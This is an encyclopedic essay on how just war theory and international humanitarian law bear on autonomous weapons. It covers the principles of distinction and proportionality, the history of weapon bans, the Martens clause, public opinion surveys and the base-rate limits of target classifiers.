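# Just war theory and autonomous weapons

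## What just war theory demands and what an autonomous weapon is

Just war theory is the tradition of moral reasoning about when people may go to war and how they may fight. It stands between pacifism, which holds that war is always wrong, and a form of realism which holds that moral rules do not apply to war. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas gave the theory its early Christian form, and Hugo Grotius and other jurists brought much of it into law. Most philosophers who work on it now defend it without religious premises.

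The rules of just war theory are addressed to people, both the rulers who decide whether to go to war and the soldiers who decide whom to shoot. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It takes over some of the soldier's work, and philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about how much of that work the rules allow a machine to do.

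### The principles

*Jus ad bellum* principles govern when it is right to go to war. They usually require a just cause (typically defence against aggression), a legitimate authority, a right intention, the failure of peaceful means, a reasonable prospect of success, and proportionality between the war's expected harms and the good it is meant to achieve. *Jus in bello* principles govern how a war may be fought, whoever started it. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, includes most of these principles, and its fullest statement is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Four of the principles bear on autonomous weapons.

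Distinction is the rule that soldiers may attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol states the rule, and Articles 51 and 52 give the details. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture).

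The rule of proportionality, set out in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that turns out badly may still have been lawful. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

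Necessity requires force to serve a military purpose that less harmful means would not achieve. No single article of the Protocol states the rule in this form, but parts of it appear in the definition of a military objective and in Article 57(3), which requires an attacker who can choose between objectives of similar military value to attack the one that endangers civilians least. Many philosophers hold that the moral principle goes further than the legal text and also protects an enemy soldier who could be captured as easily as killed.

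Precautions turn the other principles into specific duties. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose the means least harmful to civilians. They must also cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

Some states with large armed forces, including the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, are not parties to the Protocol. Many of its rules bind them anyway as customary law, though how many is disputed. According to a United Nations transcript of talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate accepted wording about states' obligations but said this did not mean recognising it as settled custom.

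### Two accounts of who may kill whom

The principles do not explain why soldiers may kill each other at all. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the modern version of the traditional answer. Walzer judges every war twice, once for the state's reasons for fighting and once for the means its soldiers use, and he holds that the two judgments are independent. In his view, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another because anyone who takes up arms becomes a danger to others and gives up the right not to be attacked. This applies even to conscripts defending their own country. Civilians keep the right because they threaten nobody. Whether workers who supply the army may be attacked depends on what they make. Workers who make shells may be attacked in their factory, but workers who make rations may not, because soldiers, like everyone else, need food even in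 peacetime.

Revisionists reject this equality. In their central text, *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to attack (lose their moral protection against being killed) by being responsible for an unjust threat, not merely by wearing a uniform. Soldiers who resist an aggressor pose a justified threat, so they have done nothing to forfeit their lives. The aggressor's soldiers wrong them by killing them, even if those soldiers spare every civilian. Revisionists compare the aggressor's soldiers to a bank robber, who cannot plead self-defence if he shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. Walzer considered the same case and thought it a poor guide to war, because the war is not the soldier's own enterprise in the way the robbery is the robber's.

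*The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), by Seth Lazar, presses a well-known difficulty for the revisionist view. Many soldiers on the unjust side bear little responsibility for the threat their army poses, because their governments conscripted or deceived them or because they never fire a shot. Many civilians also bear a little responsibility, through their taxes, votes and work. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many civilians are legitimate targets. If liability requires a lot, a country under attack may not kill most of the soldiers it has to fight, and the theory moves towards pacifism. McMahan replies that civilians are usually not legitimate targets, because they contribute too little and killing them is seldom useful as a defence.

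In practice, the law matches Walzer's view, since the Protocol binds and protects both sides equally. McMahan accepts that it should for now. Nearly every army believes its cause is just, and no court can settle the question while the fighting lasts.

The difference matters considerably for an autonomous weapon. Walzer's test of who may be attacked depends on features that an observer can at least sometimes see, such as a uniform or a place in a gun crew, while McMahan's depends on a person's responsibility for an unjust threat, which no sensor can detect. A soldier across a field cannot detect it either, so a revisionist who wants human judgement in war will look for much of it earlier, in the decision to fight at all.

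### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an instrument but left its legal force undecided. For philosophers at least, the most useful result of the talks so far is a description of the weapons themselves.

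The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) provisionally agreed on a definition in December 2025. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets, or if its user can employ it merely to damage objects.

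The group's final report of September 2026 keeps the three verbs. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes its wording, which describes a system capable of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life". On the evening the report was adopted, the group's chair put two readings on record, according to the United Nations transcript. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The second is that a weapon is autonomous if it determines what to strike within a class of targets, however carefully someone has defined the class. This differs from attacking a particular group of targets that the planners have picked out themselves, such as one identified formation.

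Lundgren and Wood point out that the prevailing definitions are broad enough to cover weapons that armies have had for decades, including missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and landmines. They also object that the report's phrase about loss of life excludes almost nothing, since debris from a purely material target can fall on people. But they find the narrower definitions worse. Some definitions cover only machines that can rewrite their own rules of behaviour in the field. No army could properly test such a weapon before using it, so this definition would settle the legal argument in advance. Another advantage of the wide definition is that it separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous weapon such as a landmine need not contain.

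Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems fall outside the definition, although people often confuse them with autonomous weapons. A person at a distant console chooses the drone's target and decides to fire. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, but a human authorises the strike. It may contain far more artificial intelligence than any mine or missile. Some analysts think leaving such software out of the Geneva talks is a serious mistake. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the agenda "very narrow" for this reason and pointed to the growing use of AI to generate targets.

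Military writers also classify these weapons by the human's role. If a person approves each strike, the human is in the loop, and the weapon is not autonomous. If a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, the human is on the loop. If a person does neither after activation, the human is out of the loop. The United States Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack without further input, even if an operator can override them.

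The line between on and out of the loop can be unclear, because the power to stop a weapon is useful only if operators have time to use it. Operators of Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun against incoming missiles, may be able to intervene. Yet the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) classes both Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out of the loop, on the grounds that no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed.

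### A weapon that hunts radars

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving on a target. A commander might send one to patrol a 5 km by 5 km square for one hour and attack any mobile air-defence radar it detects there. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the period, but does not know which radar the munition will hit, exactly when or where it will strike, or whether there is a radar in the square at all.

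One existing weapon much like this is the Israeli-made Harpy, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An army can launch it without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The library is an example of what the International Committee of the Red Cross's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2021) calls a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target.

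*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information about it, assessing how reliable that information is, establishing that the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that this particular object is the one the weapon is about to strike. In the radar case, people have done the legal part before launch by concluding that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, and they have set how close a match must be. The munition does the rest. A matching signal is good evidence that a certain type of radar is present, but it is no evidence of who lives in the house beside it, and the proportionality of the strike depends on that.

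A munition could be given the same square and hour but set to attack armed people instead of radars. A hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature and hardly ever becomes anything else. The profile "person carrying a weapon" matches soldiers, but it also matches policemen and farmers guarding livestock, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender with their rifles still on their shoulders.

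In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting all others to objects that are military by nature. Under those rules, the radar munition could remain lawful but its variant could not. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), United States policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

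### Two questions about human judgement

Almost everyone in the debate says humans must keep some control over autonomous weapons, though not all for the same reason.

One reason to object to autonomous weapons is that they may confuse farmers with fighters or fail to notice the family next door, mistakes a human would be less likely to make. Anyone who relies on this reason alone would have to drop the objection if trials showed the munition killing half as many civilians by mistake as the best human crews. There might even be a duty to prefer the machine. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a claim of this type from a preparatory meeting in September 2026, where Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

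The other reason would hold whatever the trials showed. On this view, something is wrong with a killing that no person has judged, even when the target is lawful and the machine makes no error. The ICRC statement contains both reasons. It warns that users cannot easily anticipate or limit what these weapons do, a concern that better engineering might one day resolve. It also objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, and that objection would remain however much the sensors improved.

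The GGE on LAWS agreed that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and none on machines. This does not settle the matter, because a person can use an instrument to fulfil a duty. The two camps disagree about whether a commander's duties can be fulfilled this way or require the commander to do the judging in person.

Another question is when a human must exercise judgment. Suppose the commander launches ten radar munitions into the square instead of one. A human might have to approve each dive before it happens, in which case the weapons are no longer autonomous. A human might instead have to judge each attack, deciding whether these ten munitions may go into this square for this hour, given what the staff know about the civilians there today. Or it might be enough for a senior officer to judge whether to release the weapon for a whole front or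 campaign, leaving later launches to routine.

The choice is hard because the relevant facts are not known until after the weapon is activated. The Lieber Institute essay sets out the ICRC's position that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it could make will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no particular target to verify at that point, so users cannot yet have completed this duty. He argues that if the law reserved every such assessment to humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. Someone who cares only about performance can let a sufficiently reliable machine complete the assessment, but anyone who thinks the person who dies is owed a human judgement has to explain how soon before the death, and how specific to that person, the judgement must be.

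## How the tradition has limited weapons in the name of humanity

Just war writers have usually cared more about whom soldiers may kill than about which weapons they use. Most of the tradition's principles apply to individual attacks, and the same rifle can be used in a lawful attack or a massacre. But churchmen, jurists or governments have occasionally banned a weapon outright, even for commanders who have a just cause and aim carefully. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be another such prohibition. How well it would work and what could justify it depend partly on why people accepted the earlier bans and whether armies obeyed them.

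### From crossbows to blinding lasers

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Western Church, forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, on pain of anathema. Canon 29 calls the art of using them deadly and hateful to God but gives no further reason. Historians have suggested several, including that a crossbow let a hired commoner kill an armoured knight from a distance. The ban failed even among Christians. Some canon lawyers read it as allowing these weapons in a just war, and Christian kings went on hiring crossbowmen. A crossbow bolt killed Richard I of England in 1199. The crossbow was too useful in sieges for any ruler to give up while his neighbours kept it.

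The ban on poison has lasted much better. Grotius, in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), thought that if an enemy deserved death, natural law allowed killing him by sword or by poison. But he reported that the better nations had long agreed not to use poison, and he suspected that the agreement came from kings, because guards could protect them more easily from swords than from poison. The Hague Regulations of 1899 put the ban into a treaty. The ban failed in the First World War, when Germany released chlorine at Ypres and its enemies soon used gas too. In the Second World War the European armies held large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle, mostly because each side expected the other to retaliate.

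Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, compares autonomous weapons with poison and argues that states banned poison because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. That explains the ban on poisoning wells, but not the ban on poisoned arrows, which kill only the people they hit. The older writers objected at least as much to the treachery of poison, against which courage and skill are no defence.

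Francis Lieber, a German-born jurist, drafted a code for the Union army in the American Civil War, and Abraham Lincoln issued it in 1863. Article 15 allows soldiers to kill armed enemies, and other people whose deaths are incidentally unavoidable, but adds that men who take up arms against one another "do not cease on this account to be moral beings". Under Article 16, military necessity does not justify cruelty, torture or poison, nor any hostile act "which makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult".

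Five years later Russia called a conference at St Petersburg about a bullet its own army had developed, which exploded even on hitting something as soft as a body. In the resulting declaration, states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They argued in the preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling men is enough for that. They concluded that a weapon that needlessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond this aim and is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. The states gave up very little, since an ordinary bullet also takes a man out of the fight. Air forces later fired small explosive rounds at aircraft, and the rule now survives mainly as a ban on using exploding bullets against people.

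In 1996, at the request of the United Nations General Assembly, the International Court of Justice considered whether the use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The court named two cardinal principles: states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that they could not say whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They voted on both parts of this finding together and split seven to seven, so the president's casting vote decided it. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons completely, but no state that has them has joined it.

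Blinding lasers were easier to ban. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) recounts how the ICRC campaigned with photographs of soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War. The protocol has held, and Owuamanam cites it as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. But the protocol is very narrow. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling enemy optics, and gave up only a device designed solely to cause an injury that few people would defend.

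States have also banned one kind of autonomous weapon, if Lundgren and Wood are right that the prevailing definitions cover landmines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 states joined it, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to slow it.

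Armies seem to obey a ban when the weapon adds little to what they already have, when breaches are easy to recognize, and when their rivals give it up too. Moral revulsion helps to start a ban but has seldom been enough to keep one in place. By these criteria, autonomous weapons look more like the crossbow than the blinding laser. They could make forces faster and larger, and they keep working when jamming cuts the link to an operator. Outside observers would also struggle to tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one. The laser protocol is therefore a weak reason for optimism about a ban on autonomous weapons, though this doesn't show that a ban would be wrong.

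### The grounds for condemning a weapon

People have given three main grounds for banning a weapon: that nobody can aim it at combatants alone, that it causes needless suffering, and that using it is evil in itself.

Additional Protocol I defines an indiscriminate weapon as one that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. An anti-personnel mine comes close to this, because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The radar-hunting munition does not, because it targets a type of object that is military by nature, and if its users launch it over the open sea there may be no civilians for miles. A munition set to attack anyone carrying a weapon could be indiscriminate in a market town and much less so against a warship's crew. Whether an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate therefore depends on its design and use,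 so this ground supports banning weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, as the ICRC and Owuamanam both want, but not banning autonomy as such.

The prohibition on needless suffering gives even less support to a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Autonomy is a way of choosing a target and doesn't change the kind of injury a weapon causes. A loitering munition kills with the same explosive whether a person or a program picked the target, so if the warhead is lawful on a piloted drone, it is lawful on an autonomous one.

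The remaining claim is that some methods are evil in themselves, or *mala in se*. Philosophers' usual examples are rape, torture and forcing prisoners to fight against their own side. No military advantage excuses these acts, however accurately or sparingly they are done. If killing by autonomous weapon belongs on this list, it should be banned completely, however good the machines' record. But anyone who puts it there has to explain what makes it evil. Rape and torture are direct assaults on a helpless person, whereas the target of an autonomous weapon may be an armed soldier whom anyone on the other side could lawfully shoot.

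Immanuel Kant gave a different kind of reason in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). His sixth preliminary article forbids states at war to commit acts that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace, such as assassination, poisoning, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason in the enemy state. He argued that unless each side kept some trust in the enemy's character even while fighting, they could not make peace and the war would become one of extermination. He also called these methods vile in themselves and feared that states would keep using them in peacetime. Lieber made much the same point in his phrase about the return to peace.

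An autonomous weapon is not necessarily treacherous, and one that hunts radars in an open war is no more so than a shell. It raises a problem under Kant's rule if nobody can call it off. If a government agrees to a ceasefire from noon but munitions it launched that morning are still attacking in the evening, the enemy cannot tell whether the weapons malfunctioned or the government lied. For decades, mines have likewise gone on killing farmers long after the armies went home. A small munition that waits to recognize and attack one official would also come close to the assassins Kant prohibits, though so would a human sniper with the same orders. Kant's rule therefore gives good grounds for requiring time limits and a reliable means of recall, but not for banning a weapon that has both.

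### Two meanings of humanity

The argument for a complete ban often relies on the word "humanity", which has two meanings in these texts. In the St Petersburg Declaration it means humane treatment of the victim, who should suffer no more than the purpose of war requires. In Article 15 of Lieber's code the idea concerns the person doing the killing, who remains a moral being, responsible for what he does.

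Treating people humanely and acting as a moral agent usually go together, because a soldier who remembers that he is responsible is more likely to spare a prisoner. But either can occur without the other. Suppose a munition kills fewer bystanders and maims fewer men than a frightened platoon would. Using it is more humane, but no one in the platoon has had to think about any of the people it killed. Conversely, a soldier who agonises over his duty and then burns men alive in a bunker has treated them horribly while remaining a moral agent.

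If humanity means humane treatment, the case for banning autonomous weapons depends on how they perform. Only the meaning that concerns the fighter could support a ban on weapons that perform well. Owuamanam makes such an argument, writing that a human may authorise the deployment, but at the moment of death nobody holds that death in conscience and chooses it.

But this is also true of much ordinary warfare. A gun crew firing at a map reference 20 km away does not know who is there and never sees them die, yet few people think artillery is evil in itself. A defender of Owuamanam's view could reply that an officer at least chose that place as the target, whereas nobody chose what the autonomous munition struck. This is a real difference, but a commander who sends a munition into a particular map square for an hour has also made a choice and can answer for it. Appealing to "humanity" does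 not settle whether that choice is specific enough, which is the question about timing that Sari raised against the ICRC. The claim that such a death fails to respect the person killed, usually put in terms of dignity, is separate and needs its own argument.

### The argument from the Martens clause

The best-known legal argument for a complete ban on autonomous weapons starts from the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed it as a compromise at The Hague in 1899, when the great powers and the smaller states could not agree on how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. Under the clause, people in cases that the treaty did not cover would remain protected by established usage, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. Modern versions appear in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I and in the preamble of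 the CCW.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic apply the Martens Clause to "fully autonomous weapons", which operate without meaningful human control. Control is meaningful when people understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for what it does. The two organisations argue that the clause applies because existing law covers these weapons only in general terms. The principles of humanity require humane treatment, which takes compassion and ethical judgement, and respect for human life and dignity. The organisations argue that a machine has neither compassion nor judgement and cannot grasp the value of a life. They also cite polls, expert statements and governments' positions to show that the public conscience is against such weapons. They conclude that states should ban the development, production and use of these weapons.

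Critics dispute the first step. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers whom Human Rights Watch cites as opponents, argued in 2013 that existing humanitarian law would cover autonomous weapons adequately. If distinction, proportionality and precautions already govern every attack with such a weapon, the clause may have no gap to fill.

The step about compassion has a different weakness, which is that Human Rights Watch counts the weapons themselves as "actors" that must comply with the principles of humanity. The expert group in Geneva has since agreed that humanitarian law binds people and states, not machines. A machine gun also lacks compassion, but nobody concludes that it violates the Martens clause. A better version of the argument would be that people who hand a decision to an autonomous weapon remove a protection the victim used to have, because a compassionate person might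 have decided differently. How much protection that was depends on how soldiers actually behave, which is an empirical question.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause can do. The British government told the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case that the clause does not make any weapon illegal on its own. On this reading, the clause means only that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it, and anyone who wants to show that a weapon is unlawful must still point to a rule of customary law. Human Rights Watch replies that customary law binds states anyway, so this reading makes the clause's words about humanity and public conscience redundant, and lawyers should not read a treaty as if some of its words meant nothing. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards. They can cite the trial of executives from the Krupp arms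 company, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg called the clause a "legal yardstick". The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that courts should use humanity and public conscience to interpret rules that are in doubt.

The reply that the British reading would make the Martens Clause's words empty is a good one, and it makes that reading hard to accept in full. But practice counts heavily against treating the clause as a prohibition. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said the clause undoubtedly still applied, yet it could not declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. If humanity and conscience do not by themselves outlaw nuclear weapons, they can hardly outlaw loitering munitions. Campaigners against blinding lasers also used the clause's language, but it took a protocol to ban the lasers.

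Human Rights Watch partly concedes the point, since it treats the clause as at least a set of factors for states to consider and asks them to write a treaty. In 2018 it wanted that treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons completely, and held that regulations allowing them to exist would not be enough. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), its address to the Geneva talks, it supported a draft that combines prohibitions with regulations, while asking for a ban on weapons that target people. The clause is more useful as a moral reason for states to make new law, which they can act on without first deciding what the clause prohibits.

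### Surveys and the public conscience

An appeal to the public conscience needs evidence of what the public thinks. Human Rights Watch itself warns that polls are not enough, because the wording of a question affects the answers and people may reply without moral reflection. It therefore adds the views of governments and experts.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55 percent opposed the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 percent were opposed. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter added that respondents who were unsure also leaned towards caution.

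The largest survey of this type is *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which Ipsos carried out for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Ipsos told 20,505 adults in 28 countries that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. On average 61 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and 17 percent had no opinion. A 2017 round, with slightly fewer countries, found 56 percent opposed.

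Opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest in Sweden, at 76 percent. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56 percent, but its sample was more urban, educated or affluent than its population. The same was true of the samples in China, Russia, Israel and six other countries. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that majorities were also opposed in countries developing these weapons, including Russia (58 percent), the United States (55 percent) and China (53 percent).

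Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. Sixty-six percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill because this crosses a moral line, 53 percent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent feared technical failures. Opponents made up 61 percent of everyone questioned, so about 40 percent of the whole sample gave the moral reason. In a smaller 2015 poll, the Open Roboethics Initiative questioned more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, and 34 percent rejected the weapons on the ground that humans should always make decisions about life and death. In both surveys, a large minority objected on moral grounds.

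Experiments test how firm these opinions are by giving randomly chosen groups different information. In the best-known one, published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Carpenter objected to treating such results as a measure of conscience. Horowitz defended the study in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) and credited her survey as his starting point.

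A newer poll shows the same pattern. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing "AI-enabled weapons", a wider category than autonomous weapons. Forty-eight percent opposed developing them and 39 percent supported it, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was building such AI-enabled weapons.

Carpenter has a point about these cases. Someone who would build a weapon only because an enemy is building it may still think the weapon is wrong, as many people think nuclear weapons are. Support based on fear of a rival reflects prudence rather than conscience, which is what the Martens clause concerns.

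Experiments that vary how many mistakes the machine makes are harder to dismiss, since sparing innocent people is itself a moral consideration. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka began with a simpler comparison, describing to Americans a strike that killed civilians and varying only how autonomous the weapon was. Approval fell as autonomy rose, so people do seem to object to more than the deaths the machine causes.

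The same researchers then told respondents how error-prone the weapon was. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that opinion quickly turned in favour of the autonomous weapon when it was less likely than a human-operated one to misidentify its target. Reminding people of the indignity of death by machine, or of the commander's responsibility, had little effect. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of mistakes moved opinion similarly in all four countries, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

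The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), compares autonomous weapons with other military uses of AI. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six uses on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The defence system had the least support in every country, but this ranking alone does not show that respondents rejected it, and Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as conditionally permissive. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less favourable to the fully autonomous system, but this belief had little bearing on their view of military AI in general.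 The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, where people's experience of war or their views of these weapons may be very different.

Most people in most countries dislike autonomous weapons when a pollster describes them, and a government that wants a treaty can fairly cite this. But this dislike is much weaker evidence that the public thinks using the weapons is evil in itself. Few people who think torture is wrong would change their minds if they heard that a new method picked out the guilty more reliably, yet many respondents changed their minds about autonomous weapons after hearing a very similar claim. Some opponents would surely still object whatever the error rate, but the polls suggest that they are a large minority, and it is difficult to call a minority's view the public conscience.

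## Distinction and the recognition of civilians

Many people in those surveys accepted an autonomous weapon once they heard that it was less likely than a human to misidentify its target. Whether a real weapon could be that accurate is a question about the rule of distinction. Some critics say no machine can follow the rule. Defenders reply that no weapon has to, because the rule binds the people who use it. The defenders are right about the law, but this means whoever launches the weapon has to know a great deal about its errors.

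### From a sensor reading to a lawful target

Attackers have to settle several things before they may strike. The first step is detection, which machines do well. A camera, heat sensor, microphone or radio receiver picks up a signal that stands out from the background, which shows only that something is there.

After detecting an object, an autonomous weapon must classify it. Software compares the signal with examples and gives a score to each category, such as "tank" or "person carrying a long object". In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that the AI in today's drones compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

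Image-recognition software can give weight to a detail that a person would know to ignore. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025) imagine a submarine's periscope camera filming a fishing boat. The software cannot classify the boat as civilian or military, because a harpoon on board has raised the score for "military". It highlights the part of the image that caused the uncertainty and leaves the decision to the operator, but an autonomous weapon would have no operator to consult.

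Attackers must establish a person's status or conduct. The law allows soldiers to attack members of the enemy's armed forces because of their status, whatever they are doing at the time, with exceptions for medics, chaplains and anyone hors de combat. It allows them to attack a civilian only while that civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. A sensor cannot detect status or participation directly. A uniform is good evidence of status, and a rifle aimed at a patrol is good evidence of participation. But a lookout with a mobile phone may also be taking part, and he looks like anyone else making a call.

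Even a confirmed combatant may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight. A camera can show raised hands or a man lying still, but an observer has to infer whether the man is unconscious, dead or waiting to shoot.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it said that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A soldier can follow the rule without quantifying his doubt, but software needs a threshold, and whoever sets it decides in advance how probable it must be that a person is a combatant before the weapon may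 kill him.

People do most of the work of distinguishing military targets from civilian objects before they launch a radar-hunting munition. Identifying a signal as a military radar's also identifies its source as a military target. The missile can still hit something else. In April 1999, an American radar-homing missile fired at Yugoslav air defences hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in Bulgaria, which was not in the war.

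None of the later steps is settled for an armed person. The outline of a rifle may be as easy to recognise as a radar pulse, but the difference between a fighter and a herdsman with a rifle is often how each intends to use it.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

Suppose an army sends a weapon over a district of 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants. Its classifier identifies 95 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else as combatants. These rates are hypothetical, but many engineers would consider them good.

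Suppose a weapon's classifier screens 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians, and classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 95 combatants and 495 civilians as combatants, so only 16 percent of the people it flagged would be combatants. If the weapon attacked everyone it flagged, it would kill about five civilians for every combatant.

If *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants the classifier finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are combatants is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When combatants are rare, *p* is tiny, so false alarms far outnumber correct identifications.

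The same classifier would do very well on a front line. Among 990 soldiers and ten civilians in a trench system, it would flag about 940 of the soldiers and probably no more than one of the civilians. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging distinction unless one also knows the mix of soldiers and civilians where the weapon will be used.

Better engineering would help, but the classifier's false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.05 percent. For 95 percent of the people flagged in the district to be combatants, the classifier could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 civilians.

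Checking twice also helps less than it seems to, because the weapon will often repeat its errors. If it examined all 590 people again, and the second set of errors were unrelated to the first, about 90 combatants and 25 civilians would still be flagged, so 78 percent of those flagged would be combatants. But a farmer whose hoe looked like a rifle in the first image will probably look armed in the second one too, so more civilians than that would likely remain flagged.

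A human sniper with the same error rates would mistake just as many civilians for combatants in the same population. But a patrol seldom has to judge 10,000 strangers in an afternoon, and it can question people or wait to see what they do. The problem is worst for a weapon that searches a whole population for a few combatants.

### The argument that machines cannot tell who is a civilian

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, argued in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) and *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that no robot or AI system could tell combatants from civilians. He attributed this partly to poor sensors, which engineers might improve. His deeper objection was that a computer needs a precise specification of what to look for, and the law doesn't provide one. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian negatively, as anyone who does not belong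 to certain categories of fighters, and leaves the rest to common sense, which nobody knows how to program.

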